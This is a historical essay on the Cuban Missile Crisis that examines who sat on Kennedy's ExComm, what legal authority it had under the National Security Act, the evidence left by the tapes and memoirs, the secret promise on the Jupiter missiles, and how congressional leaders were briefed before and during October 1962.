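# The ExComm of the Cuban Missile Crisis: Its Members, Its Authority and the Late Briefing of Congress

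## The crisis and how the United States could decide to use force in 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that Soviet troops were installing in Cuba. Historians usually date it from 16 to 28 October, and many think the two powers never came closer to nuclear war. For the first six days, President John F. Kennedy worked out his response in secret with a group of advisers he had chosen himself. On 22 October he formally named the group the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. That evening he told the country about the missiles on television and announced a naval blockade of offensive weapons bound for Cuba, which his administration called a "quarantine". Congress took no part in these deliberations. Its leaders learned of the missiles and the decision in a meeting that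 ended shortly before the broadcast.

The Soviet deployment followed three years of hostility between Washington and Fidel Castro's revolutionary government in Cuba. In April 1961 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, where Castro's forces completely defeated them. The Kennedy administration then began a campaign of sabotage against the island. In July 1962 Castro and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to station Soviet missiles there. Khrushchev seems to have had several motives. He wanted to deter another invasion, and the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in intercontinental missiles. American missiles in Italy and Turkey were already within range of Moscow. He also hoped to gain leverage over Berlin.

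### From the U-2 flight to the settlement

On 14 October a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, photographed missile sites near San Cristóbal. No U-2 had photographed Cuba since 29 August. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) record that Ray Cline of the CIA later told Kennedy the reasons were bad weather and a wish not to set off the anti-aircraft missiles that the Soviets were hurriedly installing. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the president about the sites at 8:45 a.m. on 16 October, and Kennedy called his principal advisers to a meeting at 11:45, according to the John F. Kennedy Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*.

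For the rest of the week the president kept to his public schedule while his advisers argued, often at the State Department. His brother Robert, the attorney general, described the efforts at secrecy in a memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969). On the night of 18 October ten men, including the driver, squeezed into Robert's car for the trip to the White House, because a line of limousines would have started rumours. That same day the president received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who assured him that Soviet arms for Cuba were purely defensive. The president had not yet decided what to do, so he listened and did not mention the photographs.

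On October 19 President Kennedy heard the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, and then left for campaign appearances in Ohio and Illinois. Robert Kennedy telephoned him in Chicago the next morning to say that his advisers were ready. At a formal meeting that afternoon, Saturday the 20th, the president said that he was ready to go ahead with the blockade and that he wanted to be able to strike the missiles from the air by Monday or Tuesday. On Sunday he questioned General Walter Sweeney, the head of the Tactical Air Command, who could not promise that a surprise attack would destroy every missile. Kennedy kept to the blockade and announced it at 7 p.m. on Monday the 22nd.

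The Organization of American States (OAS) unanimously endorsed the quarantine on the 23rd, and it took effect on the 24th. Soviet ships began to turn away from Cuba that day. By the 25th, according to an intelligence note in the U.S. State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, apparently only tankers were still on course. On the 26th Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On the 27th a second letter added a demand that the Americans take their Jupiter missiles out of Turkey, and a U-2 and its pilot were lost over Cuba. Nearly all of Kennedy's advisers urged him to refuse the trade. He accepted it in secret, publicly promising only not to invade. Khrushchev agreed on the 28th to withdraw the missiles, and the quarantine ended on 20 November.

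### The military options and Berlin

At the first meeting, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told the president he could order a quick strike without warning or build up pressure more slowly, alerting the allies and giving Khrushchev time to draw back. Most of the argument that followed was over how to combine these two courses and in what order.

The Joint Chiefs wanted a massive air strike without warning. General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, argued on October 20 that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, since the Soviets would soon camouflage them. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, replied that the Chiefs' plan involved 800 sorties, would kill several thousand Russians and would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. The rest could still be fired from mobile launchers. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, was more hopeful and put the chance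 of hitting the known targets at 90 percent, according to the U.S. State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. His estimate covered only known targets, and even 90 percent would leave missiles that could reach American cities.

Kennedy and his advisers also disagreed at first over how much to bomb. McNamara insisted from the first day that a strike include the airfields, because Cuban aircraft might otherwise bomb the American coast. On Saturday Kennedy still wanted to attack only the missiles and their sites. By Sunday he and his advisers had agreed that any strike must also hit the airfields and some anti-aircraft sites, and that military action must end in the invasion and occupation of Cuba. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, recorded both points in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General,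 Secretary of Defense*. The air strike, first considered as an alternative to invasion, was now its first stage. Landings could start about seven days after the first bombs. Robert Kennedy said the operation would require 250,000 men and 2,000 sorties, and cited one estimate of more than 25,000 American casualties.

McNamara made the case for the blockade while conceding that it would be slow, would cause political trouble at home, and might make the United States look weak. He argued that it would upset the allies least, avoid the kind of surprise attack that Americans had always condemned, and avoid a sudden blow that might provoke the Soviets into general war. Taylor objected that it did nothing about the missiles already on the island, and Kennedy observed that about fifty might be operational by mid-December. The blockade prevailed as a first step. Robert Kennedy proposed on Saturday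 to begin with it and to bomb the sites if the Soviets kept building. McCone wanted to attach a 72-hour deadline.

Diplomacy was part of every plan except the surprise strike, but the advisers disagreed about what to offer. Rusk had suggested approaching Castro privately through the Canadian ambassador, and an inspection by the OAS. McNamara thought that the United States would have to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy to get the Soviet ones out of Cuba. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to offer those missiles and the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay at the outset. Kennedy sharply rejected giving up the base, but he objected only to offering the missiles so soon.

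Berlin complicated all of these options. The western half of the city was under American, British and French control but lay deep inside communist East Germany, and Khrushchev had personally committed himself to changing that. On 19 October, in a conversation published in Naftali and Zelikow's *The Presidential Recordings* (2001), Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs that if he attacked Cuba, the way would be clear for the Soviets to take Berlin by force. He would then have no reply except nuclear weapons, and the Europeans would think of him as the trigger-happy American who had lost the city. If he blockaded Cuba, the Soviets would probably blockade Berlin and say that he had started it. If he did nothing, they would wait until the missiles were ready and put pressure on him in Berlin anyway.

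The Chiefs drew a different conclusion from Berlin. Taylor argued that the American position there rested on a credible threat to respond, and that a weak answer in Cuba would damage it. LeMay expected no reprisal if the president stood firm, and told him that the blockade was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". He cited the American landing in Lebanon in 1958, after which the Soviets had backed off, but this was a weak precedent because the Marines had met no opposition. Kennedy replied that the Soviets could not let Americans kill a lot of Russians "and not do anything". Nobody could test either prediction. But if Kennedy was wrong, a blockade would lose him time and still leave the strike available for later, whereas if LeMay was wrong, the United States could lose Berlin or begin a nuclear exchange.

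### War powers and the National Security Council

An air strike on Cuba would have been an act of war, and a blockade is legally one too. McNamara recalled in Time's *Oct. 27, 1962* that the administration preferred the word "quarantine" for that reason. The distinction matters under the American Constitution because Article I, Section 8 gives Congress the power to declare war and control of the money for the armed forces, while Article II, Section 2 makes the president their commander in chief. The text does not settle what the president may do with those forces without a declaration of war, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) calls the interpretation of the clause "complex and evolving".

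The Heritage Foundation's *Declare War* describes roughly two camps of scholars. Some hold that Congress controls war only through funding and impeachment, so a president may fight with whatever forces Congress has supplied. Many others hold that the power to declare war itself limits the military action a president may start. By 1962, presidents had in practice gained more control over the decision to use force. Congress had last declared war in 1942, and Harry Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without seeking its specific approval, relying on the United Nations Charter and his authority as commander in chief, according to 1440's *US War Powers*. The War Powers Resolution, which now requires presidents to consult Congress and report to it, was not passed until 1973.

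Within the executive branch, the National Security Act of 1947 had created the National Security Council (NSC) to "advise the President with respect to the integration of domestic, foreign, and military policies", as quoted in a history of the ExComm by Plotkin, an archivist at the Kennedy Library. The council could make recommendations, but the president decided. Dwight Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, had held weekly council meetings on Thursday mornings. Kennedy thought this system bureaucratic, so he called the council together less often and sought advice from people he thought might have something to contribute. The group he assembled on 16 October fitted this habit.

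Congress had ended its session on 13 October, the day before the U-2 flight, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Calendars of the United States House of Representatives and History of Legislation* (1963). Its members had gone home to campaign for the elections of 6 November. To get a vote on Cuba, the president would have had to call them back to Washington, and he could hardly have done that without alerting the country and the Soviets that something was wrong.

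### The evidence

Much of what historians know about these decisions comes from recordings that Kennedy made in secret. The microphones were inside the wall sconces of the Cabinet Room, and Kennedy switched on the recorder himself, so he knew when he was being recorded. The Kennedy Library's guide to the tapes, in a copy titled *The Papers of John Fitzgerald Kennedy*, lists recordings for 16, 18 and 19 October and from the 22nd onwards, but none for the 17th or for the weekend of the 20th and 21st, when Kennedy made his choice. His microphones could not pick up the meetings at the State Department. Censors have also removed passages, including eleven and a half minutes from a single tape of 23 October.

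The tapes are also hard to hear. In the John F. Kennedy Library's transcript of the first meeting, Taylor speaks of the Soviets' "rather [deceptive?]" long-range missiles. Sheldon Stern, for many years the library's historian, reports in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962* that he heard "rather defective", which makes better sense and changes the point. Stern and a colleague, Max Holland, argue that whoever transcribes such a tape is in effect writing a new source. The transcriber may even be an interested party, as when Bundy transcribed the meetings of 27 October, in which he had taken part, for Bundy and Blight (1987), in *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*.

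McCone's memoranda cover some of the meetings that the tapes missed. He wrote them for his own files soon after the event, and he was an advocate as well as a witness. In one early memorandum, which the U.S. State Department later printed, he urged a 24-hour ultimatum followed by a massive surprise strike. His raw notes are fragmentary, and his records do not always agree with other people's. According to the CIA's published collection, he met the president at 10 a.m. on 21 October, and his memorandum of that meeting describes Sweeney presenting the air-strike plan. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) places a meeting with Sweeney at 11:30 and does not list McCone as present. Either Kennedy heard the general twice that morning or one of the two records is wrong.

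Official minutes are a safer guide to who attended and what the president concluded. The minutes of 20 October are long and give each speaker's argument, but they paraphrase and leave out the hesitation and temper. Others are much less detailed. On 23 October the ExComm discussed how to brief Congress and the press, but the John F. Kennedy Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962) records only a "general discussion" and some assignments. Plotkin reports that no written records exist of the group's own meetings before the 22nd. The minutes of the 20th and 21st exist because Kennedy formally convened those two meetings as the NSC.

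Memoirs fill the gaps in the record, but they are shaped by memory and self-interest. None has been more influential than Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*. It makes a minor error in placing Gromyko's visit on Wednesday. Rusk's reminder to the president on the 16th and the president's reference to "last night" on the 19th show that the visit took place on Thursday. Stern's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, published by History News Network, makes a more serious charge. It argues that Robert Kennedy, supposedly a dove in the memoir, calls for an invasion on the first day of the tapes and stays belligerent to the end. The tapes support much of this, but Stern overstates his case in places. He rebuts the claim that Rusk often missed meetings by counting him present at 19 of the 20 recorded ones, which doesn't show whether Rusk attended the unrecorded sessions at the State Department.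 Stern also denies that McNamara became the blockade's strongest advocate, but McNamara presents the case for it in the minutes of 20 October. In the same minutes, Robert Kennedy first repeats that this is the last chance to destroy Castro and the missiles, and later proposes starting with the blockade.

Readers had to rely on memoirs and notes of the meeting with the leaders of Congress for more than thirty years. Robert Kennedy did not attend and based his account on what his brother told him afterwards. He reported that several of the leaders thought the blockade was too weak and wanted an attack or an invasion. The Kennedy Library opened the tape in December 1994, and the Deseret News reported that the government had cut 48 seconds from that day's release for national security reasons. The recording confirmed the outline of Robert Kennedy's account and added the participants' exact words.

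The advisers also discussed the legal question briefly. On 19 October Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, told them that a blockade raised no difficulty beyond the OAS and the United Nations. McCone recorded the rest of the advice in *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19*, writing that the president "needs no more authority" and that a declaration of war was not necessary. Lawyers and historians have considered the question at greater length and have given three different answers about what right so few people had to make this decision.

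## Who sat on the ExComm and by what right

The group that settled on the blockade had no legal standing until 22 October, the day of the broadcast. That day Kennedy (1962) issued *National Security Action Memorandum 196*, which established an "Executive Committee of the National Security Council" to meet at ten every morning in the Cabinet Room until further notice. His White House used National Security Action Memoranda, or NSAMs, to send presidential decisions to the departments. Kennedy made himself chairman and gave regular seats to the holders of twelve other offices. He stated the committee's purpose as the "effective conduct of the operations of the Executive Branch in the current crisis" and cited no statute.

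Four of the thirteen were members of the NSC by law. Two more were its official advisers, and Kennedy chose the other seven.

| Office named by Kennedy | Holder in October 1962 | Standing on the NSC | Route to office |
|---|---|---|---|
| President (chairman) | John F. Kennedy | Statutory member | Elected |
| Vice President | Lyndon B. Johnson | Statutory member | Elected |
| Secretary of State | Dean Rusk | Statutory member | Senate confirmation |
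| Secretary of Defense | Robert McNamara | Statutory member | Senate confirmation |
| Secretary of the Treasury | Douglas Dillon | President's choice | Senate confirmation |
| Attorney General | Robert F. Kennedy | President's choice | Senate confirmation |
| Director of Central Intelligence | John McCone | Statutory adviser | Senate confirmation |
| Under Secretary of State | George Ball | President's choice | Senate confirmation |
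| Deputy Secretary of Defense | Roswell Gilpatric | President's choice | Senate confirmation |
| Chairman, Joint Chiefs of Staff | Maxwell Taylor | Statutory adviser | Senate confirmation |
| Ambassador-at-Large | Llewellyn Thompson | President's choice | Senate confirmation |
| Special Counsel | Theodore Sorensen | President's choice | White House staff |
| Special Assistant for National Security Affairs | McGeorge Bundy | President's choice | White House staff |

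Kennedy listed offices without names, so later writers have had to supply the names, and some have made mistakes. Plotkin names Lyman Lemnitzer as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Lemnitzer held the post when Kennedy took office, but Taylor had replaced him by the time of the crisis, and the minutes of 20 October at the John F. Kennedy Library list Taylor as chairman. Plotkin also counts twelve members because he leaves out the president.

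Smith (1988), who was executive secretary of the NSC during the crisis, left out the under secretary of state, Ball, and the deputy secretary of defense, Gilpatric, when he quoted the memorandum in his history of the council. The website History in Pieces took its list from him, so it wrongly shows both men as visitors rather than regular members.

### The seats and the law

The National Security Council had five statutory members in October 1962, and Kennedy left one of them off the ExComm. The US Code's *National Security Council* (2012) prints the membership law with a note of each amendment, so the text in force during the crisis can be worked out. The 1947 act gave seats to the president, the secretaries of state and defense, the secretaries of the three armed services, and the chairman of the National Security Resources Board, which planned for economic mobilisation in wartime. In 1949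 Congress added the vice president and removed the service secretaries. In 1951 it added the director for mutual security, but a reorganisation abolished that office in 1953. Smith's list of the statutory members at Kennedy's first council meeting, in February 1961, includes no successor to that office.

The Resources Board also disappeared in 1953, but its NSC seat passed to the director of the Office of Defense Mobilization, and in 1958 to the director of the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-296* (1961) renamed that office the Office of Emergency Planning and provided that references to the old name in other laws would apply to the new one. Edward McDermott, its director in October 1962, was therefore a statutory member of the NSC, and he attended the council on both 20 and 21 October. According to Chan Robles' *Civilian Mobilization*, a reorganisation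 plan abolished the seat in 1973.

Kennedy gave no reason for leaving McDermott out. Best (2009) writes in *The National Security Council*, a history prepared for Congress, that the administration wanted the director to coordinate the management of resources in an emergency. Kennedy may have thought this role too remote from the ExComm's daily work on ships and reconnaissance flights, although the group did discuss civil defence.

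Smith called the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the director of central intelligence "statutory advisers", but the statute gave them a smaller role in 1962 than it does now. The clause that allows the chairman to attend council meetings dates from 1986, and Congress first wrote a similar one for the intelligence director in 1992. During the crisis, the law made the Joint Chiefs, as a body, the president's principal military advisers and placed the CIA under the council. Presidents had built on those provisions by having the two officials attend regularly. Taylor therefore held the only ExComm seat for the Joint Chiefs, whose other members usually did not attend.

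Kennedy could not have made his seven other choices full members of the council on his own authority. The act allowed a president to add the secretaries and under secretaries of other executive departments and of the military departments, along with the chairmen of two defence boards that no longer existed. Any addition needed the Senate's consent. Best notes that Congress debated this point in 1947, although it argued little about the rest of the council's design. Of the seven, only Dillon held an office that clearly qualified. The attorney general heads a department but is not a secretary. Ball and Gilpatric came from State and Defense, whose secretaries already had seats, so theirs were not "other" departments. Thompson, Sorensen and Bundy held none of the listed offices.

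A president could still invite whomever he liked. Truman had ordered his treasury secretary to attend every council meeting from January 1949. Eisenhower had often included the treasury secretary and the budget director. Kennedy's first meeting drew seventeen officials, more than half of them guests, and he told them he would choose whom to invite to each later meeting based on its agenda. His brother first attended in April 1961, after the Bay of Pigs.

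The committee went further than these invitations by giving the guests regular seats. In 1962 the act contained no provision on committees (the ones now in the Code date from 1986 and later), so Kennedy broke no rule by creating one, and he did not need to ask the Senate about its members. The name tied the group to the National Security Council, which Congress had founded, but Kennedy left out one of the council's five members and gave more than half the seats to people who did not belong to it.

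The Senate had confirmed nine of the thirteen members for other jobs, and two others held elected office. Only Sorensen and Bundy had been neither confirmed nor elected, because the president appoints White House staff without Senate approval. Best reports that Congress has discussed requiring confirmation for the national security adviser, Bundy's post, but has never done so. His case matters more than Sorensen's because Kennedy gave Bundy full responsibility for running the committee.

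Thompson is the least obvious of the nine. The State Department's *Ambassadors at Large* traces his post to the president's constitutional power to appoint ambassadors with the Senate's consent. *Executive Calendar* (Wheeler, 1962), the Senate's list of pending business, shows his nomination before the chamber on 2 October. Even if the Senate had never voted on it, he would not belong with Bundy and Sorensen, because the Senate had confirmed him as ambassador to Austria in 1953, according to the State Department's *Llewellyn E. Thompson Jr*.

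Confirmation to a cabinet post is weak evidence that the Senate consented to the ExComm. The Senate had approved Dillon to run the Treasury and Robert Kennedy to run the Justice Department, but nobody had asked it whether either man should advise on bombing Cuba.

### The group before the memorandum

The group had been working for six days when Kennedy issued his memorandum. Smith describes it as a senior committee made up of the president's "de facto choice of individuals". For four days its members drafted alternative responses to the missiles and listed the political, military and economic steps each would require. Smith includes two State Department officials in this early group, U. Alexis Johnson and Edwin Martin, who received no seats on the 22nd. Smith also includes the CIA's deputy director in place of McCone, who was away when the crisis began.

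Kennedy had prepared the Bay of Pigs landing in a similar way. He never put the plan to a formal NSC meeting, and worked instead with an ad hoc group that contained most of the council's members and met every three or four days as the landing approached. Bundy later attributed the failure to the members' unfamiliarity with one another and with the president, which made them hesitant about giving advice. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House assistant, admitted that he had found it hard to challenge the secretaries of state and defense and the Joint Chiefs in open meetings. In October 1962 Kennedy still chose his advisers in much the same way, but most of the senior officials had worked together for 21 months and knew each other and him far better.

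The attendance lists show that the memorandum mostly confirmed an existing membership. Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) lists eighteen participants on 19 October. Three days later, eleven of them received seats, filling every place except the president's and the vice president's. Kennedy joined them on the 20th and 21st, so twelve of the thirteen future members were present on both days. Only Lyndon Johnson is missing from the lists, so his first meeting as a member of the ExComm came after the decision he might have advised on.

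The weekend meetings were formal sessions of the NSC, so the main decision had a firmer legal basis than the late date of the memorandum suggests. Four of the five statutory members (Kennedy, Rusk, McNamara and McDermott) and both advisers were present on the 20th. The other 16 of the 22 people on the list were Kennedy's guests, staff and intelligence briefers. The legal difference between an informal meeting and a session of the council was small anyway, because the council could only recommend.

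At a third formal session on the 22nd, Kennedy and the council reviewed the state of the armed forces, settled how a quarantine would work, and agreed to consult the leaders of Congress. He made his group of advisers an official committee the same day. Zelikow and May, who edited the tape of its first meeting under the new name, say that Kennedy gathered "his chosen advisers" at ten the next morning. He had announced the blockade fifteen hours earlier. The committee could still influence how he enforced it and what he did if it failed, but he had already chosen it over an immediate air strike.

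### What the memorandum gave the committee

Kennedy gave the committee a chairman, a list of members and a time to meet. Despite the word "executive" in its title, he did not give it a vote, a quorum or the right to issue orders to any department. Its parent body could only advise, so it had no such powers to pass on. Kennedy put off the rest of the committee's "management and operation" to its first meeting.

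A September 1961 letter from Bundy to Senator Henry Jackson, who was investigating how the government made national security policy, helps explain why it mattered that Kennedy chaired the ExComm. The letter defended Kennedy's abolition of the Operations Coordinating Board, an Eisenhower committee that had followed up on council policies. None of the board's eight members had authority over the others, so it could act only when they all agreed. As chairman of the ExComm, Kennedy could let members disagree for as long as he chose and then give an order.

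The State Department's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council* show how this worked on 21 October, when the future members reviewed the draft of Kennedy's speech. Dillon and McCone wanted to announce that the navy would stop all military equipment. Kennedy preferred to name only offensive missile equipment, since he expected to know the Soviet reaction within 48 hours and could widen the blockade afterwards. Stevenson proposed an early conference with the Soviets. Kennedy refused, saying he did not want to seem to be seeking a summit because of what Khrushchev had done, and had the invitation removed from the text. He accepted McNamara's advice to leave out the number of missiles. During the discussion he also ordered a reversal of American policy on nuclear assistance to France, which he had asked Rusk to reconsider only the day before. He did not put this order or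 the text of the speech to a vote.

The committee kept the same habit after it became official. JFK Library's *Record of Action of the Third Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) records that Kennedy directed Dillon and McCone to obtain certain equipment at once. The record for 23 October is harder to interpret, because McCone repeatedly wrote "it was decided" without saying by whom. One such passage, in the State Department's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*, covers what to do if anti-aircraft missiles fired on a U-2. The Joint Chiefs were to pass the news to McNamara, and the president would decide quickly whether to retaliate. Taylor said that eight aircraft stood ready to destroy a missile site within two hours.

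If Kennedy could not be reached, McNamara would have authority to act. This was a lot of authority to delegate, since an attack on a site might kill its Soviet crew. Kennedy gave it to one cabinet officer, who was already directly below him in the military chain of command. If he had wanted the committee to hold power in his absence, this was an obvious time to say so. When the Soviets shot down a U-2 on the 27th, Kennedy was available and chose not to retaliate immediately.

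Other members used the powers of their own offices. At the same meeting Ball passed on a request from Stevenson and John McCloy, a lawyer helping him at the United Nations, for material that would convince the Security Council. The committee left the matter to McCone. He agreed to release a map, dated photographs of the sites under construction and an indication of where they all were, but not an old U-2 picture of a similar site in the Soviet Union.

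Advisers without formal power can still shape a decision by controlling what reaches the person who makes it. Smith describes a regular order of business in which McCone gave the intelligence briefing, Rusk reported on diplomacy and McNamara raised the military questions. Bundy, one of the two members who had been neither elected nor confirmed by the Senate, managed the flow of papers. In 1963 he said, half seriously, that his main contribution had been to keep a great deal of excellent advice from reaching the president, who needed time to think.

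Kennedy kept using the committee long after the missiles had left. It met with him 42 times before it stopped on 29 March 1963, including 30 times in the first month. The full NSC held only 45 formal meetings during his presidency. That winter he also consulted the ExComm about Brazil, the Congo, India and Pakistan, and a proposed nuclear force for the North Atlantic alliance. His memorandum had created it for the "current crisis", but that wording evidently did not limit him, since he could ask the same people about anything he wished.

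### The outer ring

Many more than thirteen people took part. Plotkin reports that another 59 eventually received clearance to attend, but that number covers five months, and clearance did not guarantee an invitation. Besides the members it lists, History in Pieces names 21 people who came to some meetings, including Ball and Gilpatric. Some of the others came for a single subject. Lincoln Gordon, the ambassador to Brazil, presumably attended when the committee discussed Brazil in December.

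Dean Acheson is the outsider people most often mistake for a member. He had been Truman's secretary of state and held no regular office in 1962, though Kennedy had him prepare a report on the Atlantic alliance in 1961. He took part in the meeting of 19 October, before the group had an official membership. According to the State Department's minutes, the plan on 21 October was for him to brief Charles de Gaulle, the French president, and the alliance's council. Kennedy did not include him when he named the committee on 22 October.

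Robert Lovett, Truman's last secretary of defense, was in a similar position. The minutes of the 21st list him under "Others", after the White House staff. Kennedy valued the opinion of both men, but neither was officially responsible for carrying out his recommendations, and both had left their last Senate-confirmed offices a decade before. McCloy, a third veteran of earlier administrations, had a more definite job. On 29 October, after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles, Kennedy made him chairman of a coordinating committee that linked the ExComm with the negotiators in New York. Ball and Gilpatric were its other members.

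Stevenson attended the council on both days of the weekend and then worked mostly in New York. He and McCloy came back for the ExComm meeting on the 26th. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the file* (1962), McCone listed those present as "All members plus Governor Stevenson and Mr. McCloy". Although Stevenson had the rank to speak for the United States internationally, McCone did not count him as a member.

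The non-members who attended most regularly did much of the preparation. Rusk asked Alexis Johnson on the 19th to present a programme of action, and Johnson attended the first official meeting. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, attended from the first week, and after the 22nd he led a subcommittee on what to do if the Soviets moved against Berlin. Other subcommittees worked on longer-term planning and on communications. On the 26th Kennedy suggested adding the organisation that ran covert operations against Castro as another subcommittee.

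Donald Wilson, deputy director of the United States Information Agency, which made the government's broadcasts to foreign audiences, stood in for its director, Edward R. Murrow, who was ill. On the 21st Kennedy told Wilson to go ahead with a plan to relay television signals to Cuba from a ship. When Wilson died in 2011, Plotkin, an archivist at the Kennedy Library, called him the last surviving member of the ExComm. Plotkin was using the word loosely, since Wilson was never a member under the terms of the memorandum.

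### Who was missing

The service chiefs were the most important officials who were mostly absent. Kennedy heard them as a group on 19 October, away from his other advisers. Two days later Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, came to the council to explain how the navy would intercept a Soviet ship. History in Pieces lists none of the service chiefs among those who attended the ExComm. They depended on Taylor to present their arguments there and report back. The State Department's *October 1962*, a list of documents from the crisis, includes notes of his report to them on 19 October about the previous evening's White House meeting.

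Kennedy still heard the views of the absent chiefs. Taylor pressed for an air strike on the 20th, and Robert Kennedy told the president that Bundy supported the plan and that Dillon and McCone favoured versions of it. But when McNamara questioned the chiefs' figures, Taylor had to answer for them. This arrangement suited the president, who had come to distrust military advice after the Bay of Pigs. It also gave a great deal of influence to one general, Taylor, whom the president had brought back to government after that failure.

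The service secretaries, who had come to a council meeting after the Bay of Pigs, had no seats either. No member of Congress took part. Before deciding on the Bay of Pigs plan, Kennedy had let Senator William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, attend one of the private meetings about it, on 4 April 1961. In October 1962 he did not let any senator hear the argument before he decided.

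Vice President Johnson took part regularly once he had a seat. Smith calls him an active participant, and History in Pieces does not mark him absent from any numbered meeting in October. But he could not act for the president on the committee. Kennedy asked him to preside only once, and only until Kennedy himself arrived.

### The promise on the Jupiters

The committee Kennedy had named was still too large for the most delicate decision of the crisis. On Saturday 27 October it met at 10 a.m., 4 p.m. and 9 p.m. Most members opposed trading away the Jupiter missiles in Turkey because they feared it would look like selling an ally's defences. Kennedy thought the offer would seem reasonable to most of the world, and he was unwilling to go to war over missiles he wanted to remove anyway.

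Between the second and third meetings, President Kennedy took eight members into the Oval Office: Rusk, McNamara, Robert Kennedy, Ball, Gilpatric, Thompson, Sorensen and Bundy, who described the conversation in his book *Danger and Survival* (1988). Robert Kennedy was about to see Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and needed to know what he could say about Turkey. Rusk suggested an oral message that there could be no public bargain over the Jupiters, but that the president was determined to remove them and would do so once the Cuban crisis was over. Everyone in the room accepted this and agreed to tell nobody else.

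Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin the message that evening. He said that the withdrawal would take four or five months and that the Soviets must keep the promise secret. The missiles left Turkey the following spring.

Four members, Johnson, Dillon, McCone and Taylor, did not hear of the promise. They included the vice president, who was a statutory member of the NSC, and both of its statutory advisers. Six of the seven people whom Kennedy had added by choice were in the room. The law did not oblige him to consult anyone, and on this occasion his confidence in a person counted for more than legal standing. He may also have considered the excluded members' opinions, since Dillon had argued on the 20th that any concession the Soviets would accept for the missiles in Cuba would be too great, and Taylor still wanted to bomb them.

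The idea would not have surprised Dillon, McCone or Taylor, who had all been present on 20 October when Kennedy agreed that the United States would at some point have to say it was willing to take its missiles out of Turkey and Italy, if the Soviets raised the matter. The next day he asked Nitze to study how to do it. Nitze warned that the Europeans must not conclude that the Americans were ready to remove all their nuclear weapons. On the night of the 27th, the three men did not know that the president had already made the promise. At nine o'clock they met with him and eight colleagues who did know, to discuss what to do if Khrushchev did not give way.

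The eight kept the secret for years, even when the administration denied to Congress that any bargain existed. Robert Kennedy had recorded the promise in the diaries on which *Thirteen Days* was based. Sorensen, who prepared the book for publication after Robert Kennedy's death, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the explicit bargain. Bundy had already conceded in his own book that the secrecy misled the group's colleagues and allies, the American public and their successors in government.

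## When Congress was told, and what its leaders said

Congress had no seat on the ExComm, but the administration had briefed some of its members about Cuba several times before the crisis. The largest briefing was on 4 September. Two Republican senators, Kenneth Keating of New York and Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa, were accusing Kennedy of hiding what the Soviets were doing in Cuba. According to Naftali and Zelikow, Kennedy knew slightly more than he had announced, because the U-2 flight of 29 August had photographed eight sites for surface-to-air missiles (SAMs), which are anti-aircraft weapons. He decided to publish the news that evening and to tell the leaders of both parties first. Up to fifteen members of Congress came to the Cabinet Room at five o'clock, while Bundy and Robert Kennedy finished the press statement in the Oval Office.

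General Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, told the congressional leaders about eight surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, eight torpedo boats armed with missiles, and at most 3,500 Soviet military technicians. He expected there would eventually be about two dozen SAM sites, enough to cover the whole island. He credited the news to "highly reliable" sources and did not mention the U-2. Charles Halleck, the House Republican leader, asked whether the build-up was defensive or offensive, and Carter replied that there was no sign of offensive weapons. Everett Dirksen, the Senate Republican leader, asked how long the Soviets would need to convert the sites to offensive use. Carter said they would have to build an entirely new installation. He added that the Soviets had mobile missiles for hitting targets on the ground, but that nobody had seen any in Cuba.

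Richard Russell of Georgia, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked whether the SAMs would prevent American aircraft from detecting any intermediate-range missile base the Soviets put in. Kennedy conceded that detecting one would be harder. Shortly before the meeting he had approved a U-2 flight for the next day, after Carter warned him that flying over the island might no longer be safe in a week.

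Alexander Wiley of Wisconsin, a Republican who had publicly called for a blockade, asked whether the United States was going to sit still. Kennedy answered that a blockade was "an act of war", that it might not bring Castro down for many months, and that the Soviets would obviously blockade Berlin in return. He also opposed an invasion under present conditions, but said that missiles in Cuba that could reach the United States would change the nature of the American response.

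The leaders were divided. Hickenlooper feared that Latin Americans would see the United States as a "paper tiger". Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, hoped that nobody would use the new figures to push the president into action. William Fulbright of the Foreign Relations Committee asked whether firm action in Cuba would lead the Soviets to act elsewhere, and Rusk told him they would almost certainly make a major move on Berlin. Afterwards Kennedy and McNamara met a smaller group, including Russell and Dirksen, to discuss authority to call up 150,000 reservists. Congress passed its Cuba Resolution the same month.

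As the 4 September meeting broke up, Kennedy promised to give the leaders the facts "as they come along" and repeated that ground-to-ground missiles would change the situation. He learned of such missiles on 16 October and told the leaders on 22 October. Seven of the nine legislators who had spoken on 4 September also attended the October meeting, so most of the leading critics already knew his warning and his argument about Berlin.

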